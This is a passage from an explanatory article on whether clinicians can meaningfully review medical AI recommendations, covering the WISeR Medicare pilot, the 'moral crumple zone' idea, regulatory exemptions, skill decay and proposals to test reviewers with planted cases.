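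Another example is WISeR, a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that this rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore reversed about 58% of the cases the AI had not approved (22 of every 38). This is strong evidence that the reviewers were not just agreeing with the software, but it does not show how many of their decisions were right. A reviewer whose whole job is to check requests also has more opportunity to disagree than a nurse with a full ward.

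Critics reply that a reviewer may be held responsible without having much control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who co-wrote the study of Duke's sepsis tool, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people often cannot do the checking expected of them, and that requiring it makes flawed software look acceptable.

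The American exemption gives developers a commercial reason to present their software as advice that the clinician will review, because this can keep the product outside device regulation. If the clinician has no time to review the advice, the developer still keeps the exemption, and the clinician may be held responsible for any resulting mistake. This is less of a problem under the European rules, because Article 26 requires hospitals to give overseers training, authority and support, and developers of high-risk systems must also meet requirements on accuracy and risk management. Nobody knows yet how well hospitals will meet their obligations.

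In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) warns that pathologists who let AI classify the routine cells in bone marrow samples may gradually lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. Gitau does not measure this loss. If the warning is right, a hospital could test its reviewers and find them competent when it installs the software, but have much weaker oversight several years later with the same staff and written policy.

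Gitau wants clinicians to document that they have confirmed each AI recommendation before it enters the medical record, and wants software to make disagreement easy. The documentation requirement could easily become another box to click, and clinicians might give it as little thought as the Saudi doctors gave their override reasons. The record would then contain a signature for legal purposes whether or not anyone had checked the patient.

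The two sides partly describe different situations. A doctor who receives a sepsis alert can examine the patient and find information the model lacks, so a review has a fair chance of catching a false alert. Doctors may, however, have nothing to compare with a one-year risk estimate built from dozens of inputs. The FDA includes omissions in its definition of automation bias, but a rule that lets clinicians review recommendations does little for patients who stay below the alert threshold, because there is usually no recommendation to review.

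Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an organisation must show its reviewers can catch errors before it relies on them as a safeguard. Green wrote about government agencies, but a hospital could apply the same rule by testing its clinicians with planted cases. It could also repeat the test every year or two to check whether their skills were fading.
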